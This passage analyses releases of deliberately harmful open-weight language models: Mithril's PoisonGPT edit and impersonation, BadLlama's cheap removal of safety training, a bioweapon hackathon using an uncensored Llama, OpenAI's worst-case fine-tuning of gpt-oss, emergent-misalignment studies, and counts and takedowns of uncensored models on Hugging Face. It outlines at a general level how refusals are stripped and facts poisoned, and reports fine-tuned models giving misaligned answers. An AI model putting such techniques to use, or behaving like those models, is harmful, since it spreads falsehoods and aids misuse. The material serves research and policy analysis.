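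Huynh and Hardouin tested the edited model on ToxiGen, and its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent. They concluded that a hub that tested every upload would still let the model through. They are probably right, but ToxiGen is poor evidence for this. It measures how well a model detects hate speech, so a model that gave dozens of false answers about history might have passed as easily. The result is therefore also weak support for their claim that the model stayed accurate on everything else.

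A general knowledge test would not have helped much either. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions, so one extra wrong answer would lower the score by 0.12 percentage points, and only if the test included a question about the moon landing. A tester who didn't know which fact had been changed couldn't look for it. Comparing the file with EleutherAI's original would have revealed a difference immediately, but only someone who already suspected an imitation would think to do that.

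### The missing "h"

Mithril uploaded the model under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, which made GPT-J. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), Mithril warned on the page that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but did not mention that the model would give a false answer. After more than 40 downloads, Hugging Face disabled the page for breaking its terms of service. "Intentionally deceptive content goes against our content policy," said Brigitte Tousignant, the company's head of communications.

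Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it. He thought it highly unlikely that anyone had left out the "h" by accident. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of doing harm, but it weakens the demonstration, because the false name was supposed to show how an attacker could trick people and, by Huynh's account, it probably tricked nobody.

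The impersonation was also unnecessary. Huynh and Hardouin had called that step "optional" and conceded that it was easy to defend against, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its real Hugging Face page. Their more interesting claim was that an edited model can pass ordinary tests, and they could have shown this under any name. After Hugging Face disabled the impersonating page, Mithril directed readers to a copy under its own name, which worked just as well for testing. To find out whether people could spot the edit, the company could have asked volunteers to compare the edited model with the original.

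Mithril's blog post also promoted its own forthcoming tool, AICert, which was meant to prove cryptographically which data and code had produced a model, and invited readers to join a waiting list. Tousignant agreed that the origin of models was a key issue but said that Mithril's framing served as an advertisement. A certificate could have shown that the edited weights did not come from EleutherAI's training run. But someone who overlooks a missing letter may not check a certificate either, and a certificate can't show that the training data was true.

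Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face before the upload but didn't mention its plan. Huynh explained that the model was weak and almost identical to the original. He later said that more coordination would have been useful "to properly market our findings", which suggests he still saw this as mainly a publicity problem.

Unit 42 found a more serious weakness involving model names and reported it to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. If someone deletes or transfers a model, an attacker may be able to register the abandoned account name and put a malicious model at the old address. Software that fetches models by name alone will then download it, even if nobody has mistyped the name.

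### BadLlama, described but not released

In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues also wanted to warn people, but they did not release their model. Most of the team worked at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. They started with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat. Meta had carefully trained it to refuse harmful requests, hiring more than 350 people for one stage of the work. The team undid this training for less than $200. They estimated that pretraining the model had required about $550,000 of computing.

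The BadLlama team gave 520 harmful instructions to Meta's model, to their own unreleased model, and to the publicly available version of WizardLM-Uncensored that Hartford had built on Llama 2. Meta's model refused 99 percent, Hartford's 13 percent and BadLlama 2 percent. These figures were rough because the team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot". They therefore also hired three contractors to judge answers to another 783 requests, without telling them which model had written which answer. BadLlama followed about 99.5 percent of the instructions in most categories and 90 percent of those asking for hate speech, while Hartford's model followed between 60 and 80 percent.

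Gade and colleagues withheld the weights, the training data and the method. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) explain the reasoning in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, which reports the experiment on a 70-billion-parameter model described earlier. They kept the weights private and took precautions against theft because somebody might misuse the modified model. They also did not publish their data or exact method, since somebody might repeat the work and misuse the result.

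Withholding the weights weakened the argument very little. Readers could not check the figures, but they had good reason to believe them, because Hartford's public models had already shown that fine-tuning could produce a chatbot that rarely refused requests, and other research groups had reported similar results on Llama 2.

Withholding the method achieved less, because keeping a method secret delays misuse only if others are unlikely to find an equally good one soon. By the next summer, when the follow-up *Badllama 3* (2024) appeared, removing the safety training from a newer 70-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 with standard techniques. According to the paper, the computing time for such work had fallen from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. By then, Arditi and colleagues had also published the refusal-direction method, which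 needed no retraining.

### The pandemic hackathon

A model's refusal rate doesn't show whether its answers would help anyone do harm. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tried to investigate this with 17 people in the Boston area, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology. They asked the participants to pretend to be terrorists seeking a virus from a historical pandemic. The researchers chose a virus to which most people now have some immunity, so that the study would be less dangerous if information leaked.

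Each participant used two models side by side for one to three hours and could also search the web. One was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with its safety training intact. The other, which the researchers called "Spicy", was an uncensored version that someone had already published on Hugging Face. The researchers had trained it further on academic papers. They told participants to state their pretended intentions openly, which made the ordinary model refuse nearly everything, so it could stand in for a future model with very good safeguards.

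The Spicy model nearly always tried to help, and all but one of the participants found it much more useful. Nobody obtained all the necessary information, though one person came very close. Invented references and false statements wasted a lot of their time. The researchers asked the Spicy model for the information participants had failed to find, and it could supply every missing piece. But the researchers already knew what to ask and could recognise a wrong answer, so this is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

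Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would enable many more people to acquire biological weapons, however good the original safeguards were. They proposed making developers who release weights liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set threshold and requiring them to carry insurance.

*Propaganda or Science*, an essay by the blogger 1a3orn, criticizes the study mainly for having no group that used only the internet. The researchers had compiled their checklist of necessary information from public sources, so an expert could evidently find it without a chatbot. But without an internet-only group, nobody can tell how far the participants would have got with a search engine. The comparison between the two models is also imperfect, because each participant used both and could build on either one's answers. The hackathon does show that a model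 without refusals will discuss subjects that the original won't, but the researchers could have shown this without participants, by counting refusals.

1a3orn also criticised a later revision of the paper. Critics had objected that the researchers trained the Spicy model on virology papers and then blamed the model for containing that information. The revision said this training had made no appreciable difference but reported no experiment comparing the model before and after.

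One of the paper's authors replied under the essay, conceding that an internet-only group, which the team had considered and decided against, would have made the study much more rigorous. The author also agreed that the results did not show that current open-weight models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by the forecast about future models. On this view, a language model is dangerous mainly because it can serve as a cheap tutor in difficult science for beginners, rather than because it knows secrets. That is plausible, but it is an argument about future technology, and the hackathon adds little support for it. 1a3orn also points out that one could have said much the same about search engines.

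The essay also suggests that Open Philanthropy, which funded this study and much related work, may have wanted evidence for restricting open models. A commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute of a researcher who argued that lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to making such weapons. The missing comparison group is a serious flaw regardless of who funded the study.

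*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) found that this study, one of seven on misuse that it reviewed, gave no evidence of marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already create. It did find considerable marginal risk from the use of open models to make fake nudes. It also cites two studies that did compare language models against internet access and found that the models did not significantly increase access to the relevant information. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly says that people with internet access alone did about as well as people who also had a chatbot from 2023.

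Those findings are about old models, and the forecast by Gopal and colleagues has held up better than their experiment. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as "High" capability in biology, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the larger of the two versions as dangerous as possible, roughly as the BadLlama team had urged developers to do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that companies usually test the version they are about to release, although an attacker can change it. On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed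 the refusals and trained the model further, it scored higher than human experts, who scored about 20 percent.

The researchers imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. They compared these versions with several open-weight models from China and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High in both subjects.

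In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit where several of the hackathon's organisers worked, helped run further tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these, and three to five points better than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The extra training barely helped with hacking. The original model had not refused any of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from problems largely unrelated to security, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

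According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either subject. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI kept the altered versions private and described how it trained them only in general terms. Wallace and colleagues thought a fuller account might help attackers, but judged this much detail worth publishing for openness.

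Some suspicion is natural because OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, but if anything, its comparison with competitors overstated the risk gpt-oss added. The researchers did not give the Chinese models the same malicious training, so those models' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores indicated.

A bigger problem is that if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, many small increases could add up to a very dangerous model that nobody decided to allow. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. They also acknowledge that their hacking exercises included no real, previously unknown flaws. A year later, GLM-5.3 found several such flaws in a popular browser in a day, so the reassuring results for gpt-oss don't show what a modified model can do now.

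### Emergent misalignment and the case for sharing

Other research depends on harmful models that many people can examine. Two 2025 papers, *Emergent Misalignment* and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, described a surprising side effect of fine-tuning. The first reported that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Both teams shared models or data so that others could look for the cause.

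*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured emergent misalignment in three models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject. The researchers asked each model 168 questions outside its subject, eight times each, for a total of 1,344 answers per model. The model fine-tuned on medicine gave misaligned answers 26.8 percent of the time, the one on finance 34.5 percent, and the one on sports 27.3 percent.

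They also measured the change from the original model directly. They took pairs of answers to the same question, one misaligned and one acceptable, and calculated how likely each model was to produce them:

S = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(acceptable answer)

ΔS = S after fine-tuning − S before

A positive ΔS means that fine-tuning moved the model towards the misaligned answer. In the main set of 50 pairs, ΔS was positive for all 50 in the medical and finance models and for 49 in the sports model. In a second set of ten pairs, it was positive for nine in each model. The answers all came from the medical model, and the researchers had hand-picked the main set from its output, so the medical model's result is not surprising. The finance and sports results are better evidence, because those models moved the same way on answers they had not generated.

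The misalignment is broad, but some questions bring it out much more than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no good way to teach a model the narrow task equally well while keeping it better aligned on everything else.

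Hobbyists who fine-tune a model on one kind of bad advice can't assume that its other answers will stay the same. Fafuła similarly found that abliteration changed more than refusals.

Researchers also could not do this work from a written description, because they need to look inside the networks and compare them. The risk of sharing these models seems fairly low. A model that unpredictably gives bad answers to about a third of questions would be a poor tool for a criminal, whereas BadLlama reliably followed instructions. The people most at risk are those who might mistake such a model for an ordinary one, so labeling it clearly matters more than keeping it secret.

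### What to publish and whom to tell

These researchers and companies all stated a purpose, as did Kilcher. Mithril called its article "purely educational". A stated purpose is therefore a weak test of whether a release is responsible. A better test is whether the purpose requires everything the maker wants to publish. Researchers studying emergent misalignment need the models or the data to recreate them. The BadLlama team needed only to report refusal rates, and OpenAI only to report scores. Mithril had a reasonable case for sharing its edited model, but not for using a false name.

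Consent is easiest to get when researchers recruit the people involved. The hackathon's participants knew what they were taking part in, and MIT's ethics board had classed the study as exempt. People who came across PoisonGPT had only its label to inform them, and it left out the most important fact, the false answer the model had been edited to give. Disclosing that answer would have revealed the deception, but other researchers could still have studied the edit.

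Researchers can also share sensitive material with selected people, much as Oakden-Rayner had suggested for GPT-4chan. Gopal and colleagues left most of the hackathon's chat logs out of their paper but consider requests from people with a legitimate interest. Lermen and colleagues share their set of harmful test questions in the same way. However, sceptics then have to ask permission from the researchers they want to check. That was a drawback for the hackathon, because its conclusions depended heavily on how the team had judged the conversations.

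Using a small model reduces the risk if the effect also appears in small models. The Harvard group that mixed 4chan posts into its training data used a model with only about a billion weights, and Huynh defended PoisonGPT partly by arguing that GPT-J was not very powerful. The hackathon's organisers and OpenAI had less choice because they wanted to know what capable models could do. The organisers used the largest Llama 2. The case for keeping a modified model private is much stronger when a study needs a powerful one.

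Wallace and colleagues offered their tests as a guide for other groups planning to release open-weight models, and OpenAI wrote in its model card that developers should test the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify a model. This guidance covers what to do before publishing an ordinary model, but not what an independent researcher should do with a harmful one. The two risks that Lermen and colleagues describe, direct misuse and copying of the method, are a better starting point for that decision, though they do not include deception of the people who download the model.

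Telling the host in advance takes a researcher almost no effort. If Mithril had done so, Hugging Face could have asked it to use its own name from the start, or to state on the model's page that the model gave a false answer. Notice is not enough if the host isn't ready to act on it. Hugging Face wasn't ready when Kilcher contacted it before uploading GPT-4chan, but by July 2023 it had a content policy and a way to restrict downloads.

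## How uncensored models are copied, and what taking one down achieves

Hugging Face can disable a model's page, as it did with PoisonGPT, but any copies on other pages and sites stay up. Uncensored language models usually have such copies, because after one person removes a model's refusals and publishes the result, others compress it, repackage it for different programs and publish it again from their own accounts. The 10a Labs survey, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, calls the people who remove the refusals producers and those who republish the models redistributors. It concludes that redistributors keep these models available whatever happens to the originals.

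### How 10a Labs counted

The team searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories. A repository is a page with its own set of files, so one model can appear in many repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5 then rejected 30 percent of the candidates as false matches and sorted the other 12,360 into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges (models that blend the weights of others) and 178 malicious datasets.

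The sorting is the weakest part of the survey. GPT-5 classified each repository once, no person checked its decisions, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong. If only 300 of the supposed originals were really copies, the average would rise from 2.4 copies per original to 2.7. The lab also reported no test of whether the models still refused any requests. The survey left out private repositories and Chinese hubs such as ModelScope, so the true supply is probably larger.

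On GitHub, the team narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications built around uncensored models. It classed 411 of these (25 percent) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, and reported no harmless category. "Explicitly malicious" covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe an erotic story generator.

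The survey's totals suggest the label was broad. It lists 257 cybersecurity tools, nine malware generators and 92 applications for sexual role-play or stories. Even if all 358 were malicious, at least 53 of the 411 must have come from other categories, such as general chatbots and document tools. The 25 percent is therefore a poor estimate of the share of applications that people built for crime.

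### Who makes the copies

10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors of uncensored models. Only 24 percent of producers, or about 250 accounts, also redistributed models, and 61 percent of producers published only one. The redistributors took models from public pages, with no sign that the two groups coordinated.

The largest redistributor, which describes itself as a team, has published 2,905 compressed copies of uncensored models. It runs a partly automated service that takes requests in public and has had about 3,000 discussions so far. Someone who finds a model too big for their laptop can ask for a smaller version without knowing how to make one.

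One producer's 192 original models led to about 1,800 copies, or roughly nine each, while other producers' originals averaged just under two.

This makes the popular models harder to eliminate. Suppose Hugging Face removed 90 percent of all uncensored uploads at random. A model with an original and two copies would have a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of disappearing completely, while a model with an original and nine copies would have a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰). Real removals would not be random, because searching for a model's name would find many of its copies at once. But some copies are also on Ollama, whose library Hugging Face does not control.

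### Why the counts disagree

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories from 1,303 Hugging Face accounts. Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 tagged models in July 2026, but these counts measure different things.

| Source | Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models* | 3,471 | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Originals only |
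| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Up to 9 September 2025 | Originals and copies, including models found by searching for "roleplay" |
| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic |

Most of the gap between the first two totals comes from copies. According to 10a Labs' figures, producers had published just under 2,000 originals before Heretic sped up production in November 2025. Adding an average of 2.4 copies of each brings the total to about 6,600 repositories. Sokhansanj's total is higher partly because he included models from 2023, and partly because "roleplay" brings in models made for fiction, whose makers may never have removed any refusals.

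Stokel-Walker's figure is lower than Sokhansanj's even though it is more recent, probably because it depends on three labels that many uploads don't carry. Lin and colleagues' count of 11,598 is higher than any of these because it also includes base models that had no refusals to remove. The 10a Labs figure of 3,471 is the best guide to how many uncensored models people have deliberately made, while the larger totals are closer to the number a visitor can download from the site.

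Sokhansanj also tested how some of the models responded to unsafe requests. In the first version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 20 modified models complied with an average of 74.1 percent of these requests, compared with 18.8 percent for five ordinary models. The journal version (2025), published a month later, gives 80.0 and 19.2 percent. 10a Labs cites the older figure.

Neither average applies to all 8,608 repositories, because Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models and took one from each family his program identified. An AI model drafted the requests and he edited them. Another model graded the answers, counting vague compliance as compliance. Some requests broke Chinese rules on subjects such as "social stability", and unmodified models often answered those too. In the first version, the modified models scored between 35 and 96 percent, and the lowest scored below one unmodified model,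 which scored 41 percent. An "uncensored" label therefore doesn't reliably show what a particular model will do.

By his figures, people had downloaded the 8,608 repositories about 43.1 million times in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single popular Qwen model. The number of users must be smaller, since anyone who runs a model on a new machine may download it again.

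### Removing the three largest redistributors

10a Labs calls redistribution the "narrowest point" in the supply of uncensored models, because three accounts made more than half the copies. This suggests that Hugging Face could ban those three accounts and ignore the thousand or so producers.

The three accounts had published 2,905, 936 and 364 copies, or 4,205 of the 8,164. Removing those copies would leave the 3,471 originals and 3,959 copies, an average of about 1.1 per original. Some models would lose all their compressed copies, while popular ones would keep several. Anyone who wanted a missing copy could make one from the original or ask another redistributor.

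New uploads would also make up the loss. In early 2026, people uploaded between 879 and 1,077 uncensored models and copies a month. If the ban halved that rate, the site would still receive another 4,205 in about nine months.

The ban would also remove many ordinary models. The third account belongs to a student who had converted more than 26,000 models of every kind. Its 364 uncensored copies are about 1.4 percent of that total, although 10a Labs gives the share as 6 percent without explaining the difference. Hugging Face could delete only the uncensored copies, but it would have to identify them one by one, which the plan was supposed to avoid.

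People evidently do use the compressed copies, so a ban would inconvenience some of them for a while. The first version of Sokhansanj's paper counted compressed copies as 47.5 percent of repositories but only 10.1 percent of downloads. The download figure is almost certainly too low, because the account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest maker of compressed copies had 21.5 percent of all downloads in the same data. Sokhansanj treated any repository without a clear sign of compression as full-sized, which probably put many compressed copies in the wrong group.

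### An account with 936 copies disappears

One of the three accounts, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face along with all its models some time after 10a Labs finished collecting data in March 2026. It had picked out models whose names or descriptions mentioned uncensoring and published 936 compressed copies of them.

The survey presents this as evidence that takedowns don't work. It asserts that the 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem", but does not report how many do. 10a Labs had the list and could have checked how many of those models were still available in compressed form elsewhere. Other redistributors had probably copied many of them, but that is a guess based on the averages. Without Triangle104, the survey's total would fall to 7,228 copies, still about two per original.

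Nobody has publicly explained why the account disappeared. Hugging Face may have removed it for its content. The site's rules also prohibit spam, including "excessive bulk activity", according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service. An account with hundreds of automated uploads might break that rule, but so might the largest redistributor, and the survey does not mention any action against it. The owner may also have deleted everything, in which case the disappearance is not evidence of how Hugging Face enforces its rules.

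The loss may not have affected many users either. In Sokhansanj's charts of leading accounts, Triangle104 came second by number of repositories but 25th by downloads. Counting how many copies a takedown removes can therefore greatly overstate its effect.

### Microsoft deletes WizardLM 2

The WizardLM team at Microsoft, whose earlier training data Hartford had filtered, tried to withdraw its own model, WizardLM 2. It released the open-weight language model in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. In a 16 April explanation reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. According to a news report quoted on Slashdot, Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every AI model before publication.

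404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model in the few hours before Microsoft withdrew it and put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. A cloud company, OctoAI, had also started offering the model to customers. It kept the model available after the withdrawal and ran its own toxicity test.

WizardLM 2 was an ordinary model that Microsoft had released without completing a check, so the people copying it had no particular reason to think it dangerous. Its deletion is still better evidence than the disappearance of Triangle104, because we know who deleted the model and why, and that copies survived. Microsoft gave no warning, whereas Civitai's users had longer to prepare before the site banned models of real people, and 404 Media found that they had organised to save thousands of those models.

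The case does not show how much a determined company could achieve. Microsoft declined to comment, and the reports don't mention any attempt to have the copies removed. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it could presumably have deleted the copies there. It could not have deleted those on private computers, and people could upload them again later.

### Does removal have to be complete?

A removal can be useful even if determined people get around it, as Alan Woodward argued about the hacking models. The 10a Labs survey supports this better than its own conclusion suggests. It argues that removing originals "does not meaningfully reduce availability", which is probably true. But it also found that developers used whatever was easiest to get, such as Dolphin, which came with Ollama. If convenience matters that much, removing the most convenient copies should change what people use, even if others remain.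 Downloads are also heavily concentrated. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts had 60.6 percent of them. (10a Labs misquotes this as the top 5 percent of producers accounting for 60 percent of the models.)

Removing one uncensored model from Hugging Face delays a user by perhaps a minute, because the site has several thousand similar ones. To cause much inconvenience, Hugging Face would have to remove most of them and keep removing new ones. Even then, people could use Heretic to uncensor an ordinary model small enough for their computers.

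Removal could accomplish more with models as large as GLM-5.3. Anyone without the hardware needs a company to run the model for them, and few companies ran uncensored models in 2025. The journal version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies. Venice and Abliteration AI do sell access to uncensored models, but a hub and a handful of hosts could still make a large one considerably harder to use by removing it or refusing to run it.

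The other argument for removal is that uploaders learn from it what the community won't accept. They can learn this only if they know why a model was removed. Hugging Face has not explained the disappearance of Triangle104, or why it removed a model advertised for offensive hacking in October 2026.

Redistributors might be the best people to approach about a norm. There are few large ones, they already take requests in public, and most are less attached to a particular model than its maker is. Sokhansanj thinks this concentration makes community-based regulation possible. Hugging Face could ask the largest redistributors to turn down requests for models advertised for crime. A general conversion service might well agree, since it would lose little, but an account that exists to spread uncensored models probably would not.

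### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or produce malicious code, but it doesn't ban uncensored models as such. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* also lists prohibitions on sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, other people's private information and material that infringes intellectual property.

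The words "designed to" in the policy protect the novelists Hartford mentions and the security researchers who need a model that will discuss malware. They also mean that two identical sets of weights can have different status if one is labelled "for research" and the other "for ransomware".

Another clause depends less on the uploader's purpose. According to ConductAtlas, the policy as it stood on 22 August 2026 requires users to take active steps before uploading to reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. Someone who strips out a model's refusals has arguably done the opposite, whatever their reason. Read strictly, the clause could cover most abliterated models, unless their makers added some other safeguard. Thousands of these models remain on Hugging Face, so the company evidently does not read the clause that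 way.

Hugging Face could act even without that clause. According to ConductAtlas, the company reserves the right to moderate content outside the listed categories case by case, and the policy gives no criteria for doing so. This lets the company respond to new dangers but gives uploaders little idea of what to expect. The policy also allows measures short of removal, including "unranking", which ConductAtlas lists without defining. Unranking presumably makes a model less prominent on the site. That would be a sensible compromise for the ordinary uncensored models that Hugging Face wants to keep, since anyone looking for one could still find it.

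### How it has enforced the rules

The company has mostly acted against individual models that attracted attention. It blocked GPT-4chan after a public argument and PoisonGPT for deception, but left Hartford's WizardLM-Uncensored alone. It has never given a model's lack of refusals as the reason for removing it.

Hugging Face's decisions have also been inconsistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice. A Hugging Face co-founder removed one, citing the company's rule against impersonation without consent and another program's ban on political uses. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Hugging Face was blocked in China at the time, which it called "regrettable", so people could reasonably suspect it of trying to please the Chinese government. It may also have acted only on models that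 somebody had reported.

Hugging Face's handling of fake nudes of real people is a clearer failure, because its own staff had condemned them. Transformer points out that a group of the company's executives wrote in Teen Vogue in 2024 that non-consensual deepfake pornography was "massively harmful" and had to end. A year later the site was slow to remove tools for making it, even after journalists had sent links to them.

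Hugging Face's reporting system may discourage some complaints. According to its *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, where the uploader can answer and others can see how the company handles the report. But Lauren Oakden-Rayner received a stream of hateful messages after she publicly criticised GPT-4chan, and a woman who finds an adapter made to depict her may not want to announce it to the people who use it. Reports about comments go to the moderation team, and the site could offer the same option for models.

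In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face argues that models are unusually hard to moderate because they change quickly and can produce such varied output. That is a good reason to judge difficult cases individually, but not to leave up a model whose description advertises something the policy forbids.

### What Nvidia might change

In September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before to protect its independence. The sale has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still expected it to close in the first half of 2027.

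Nvidia promises in its announcement that the site will stay open to models from every developer and that customers won't have to use Nvidia chips. It also offers help with "safety" and evaluating models, but the announcement doesn't mention uncensored models or the content policy. With Nvidia's money, Hugging Face could afford more moderators and could test popular uploads instead of relying on their labels.

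Whether Nvidia would want this is harder to predict. It sells the chips that run open-weight models, so it gains when people use these models more, whether or not the models refuse requests. But it is also a much bigger target for lawsuits and regulators than Hugging Face. A machine-written summary of Nvidia's securities filing, secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), mentions a new warning to investors that governments might restrict open models and so affect the platform. If Nvidia is worried about that, it might remove the most embarrassing uploads to make restrictions less likely.

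The US Justice Department is looking into whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The inquiry is about competition, but the same control would let one company decide which modified models more than 18 million users can easily find. Stricter rules might reduce casual use of uncensored models, but they might also remove legitimate ones and leave their makers without an equally large site to use instead.

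Some uploaders might leave if the rules tightened. One user who commented on the announcement at Hugging Face expected the terms of service to change and was already looking for alternatives, "peer to peer if needed". In a peer-to-peer network, users send files directly to each other, so no host can remove a model or put a warning on its page. One angry comment is weak evidence that many people will move, and most would probably stay where models are easiest to find. But the largest redistributors already automate much of their work, so they could set up elsewhere more easily than most other uploaders.

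## Licences, laws and technical safeguards that might bind independent builders

An uploader who leaves Hugging Face for a peer-to-peer network no longer has to follow Hugging Face's content policy, but the law and the original developer's licence still apply. The developer can also try to make the weights themselves hard to misuse, wherever people copy them.

### What a licence can forbid

A licence sets the conditions on which people may copy and change a model. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, written for ordinary software, set very few conditions and don't limit what people use the work for. Anyone who republishes the work must keep the copyright notice and, under Apache, mark the files they changed. GPT-J has an Apache licence, so Kilcher, Morais and Mithril Security were free to modify it, though the licence does not cover the developer's name, which Mithril imitated. Mistral-Small-24B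 has the same licence, which allowed Venice to commission a version without refusals.

Meta's licences for its Llama models include a policy that forbids using the models for weapons, malware and other harmful purposes. The policy for Llama 3.2 also forbids deliberately removing its safety measures, so someone who abliterates that model breaks the licence even if they only want to write a fictional murder scene.

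In general, only the copyright holder can enforce these terms, so someone harmed by a modified model can't rely on them. Meta would have to identify the builder or ask the hub to take the model down. It does not seem to have taken action against Hartford for labelling LLaMA-based weights as Apache-licensed. A lawsuit would also be risky for Meta, because weights are computed rather than written by a person, and it is unclear whether copyright protects them.

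A builder can avoid restrictive licence terms by starting from a model with a permissive licence. Z.ai's terms for GLM-5.3 are close to the MIT licence, so the company had little ground to object to the hacking versions.

The EU's AI Act gives developers a mild incentive to keep their licences permissive, because it spares them some paperwork if they release a model under a free and open-source licence. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) says a licence does not qualify if large companies need separate permission. Llama's licences require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. A licence can still qualify if it restricts uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, and developers may check users' identities before a download. But the licence must let people alter the model without restriction, so a ban on removing safety measures would probably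 disqualify it.

### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently do many different tasks. A provider can be an individual who lives outside the EU and gives the model away. The Commission counts a model's first upload to a public hub as placing it on the market, provided that people in the EU can download it. That seems to describe Hartford, but the definition covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". A hobbyist with no business might fall outside it. Venice has paying customers, so it would have trouble arguing that its activity isn't commercial.

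The Act does not specify when modifying someone else's model makes a person the provider of a new one. The Commission addressed this on 18 July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

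It measures computing in operations, such as single additions or multiplications. For most language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training. The 6 is there because predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

A developer might train a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Someone else might then fine-tune it on 70,000 examples, about as many as in the set that Hartford filtered. With 500 tokens per example and three passes through the set, the model would process 105 million tokens during fine-tuning.

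| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 105 million | 5.0 × 10¹⁸ |

The fine-tuning run is nearly 50,000 times too small to count. Abliteration needs even less computing, because it involves no training. The Commission has a fallback threshold for modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took. For an ordinary model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, and this fine-tuning run would still be about 6,600 times too small to meet it.

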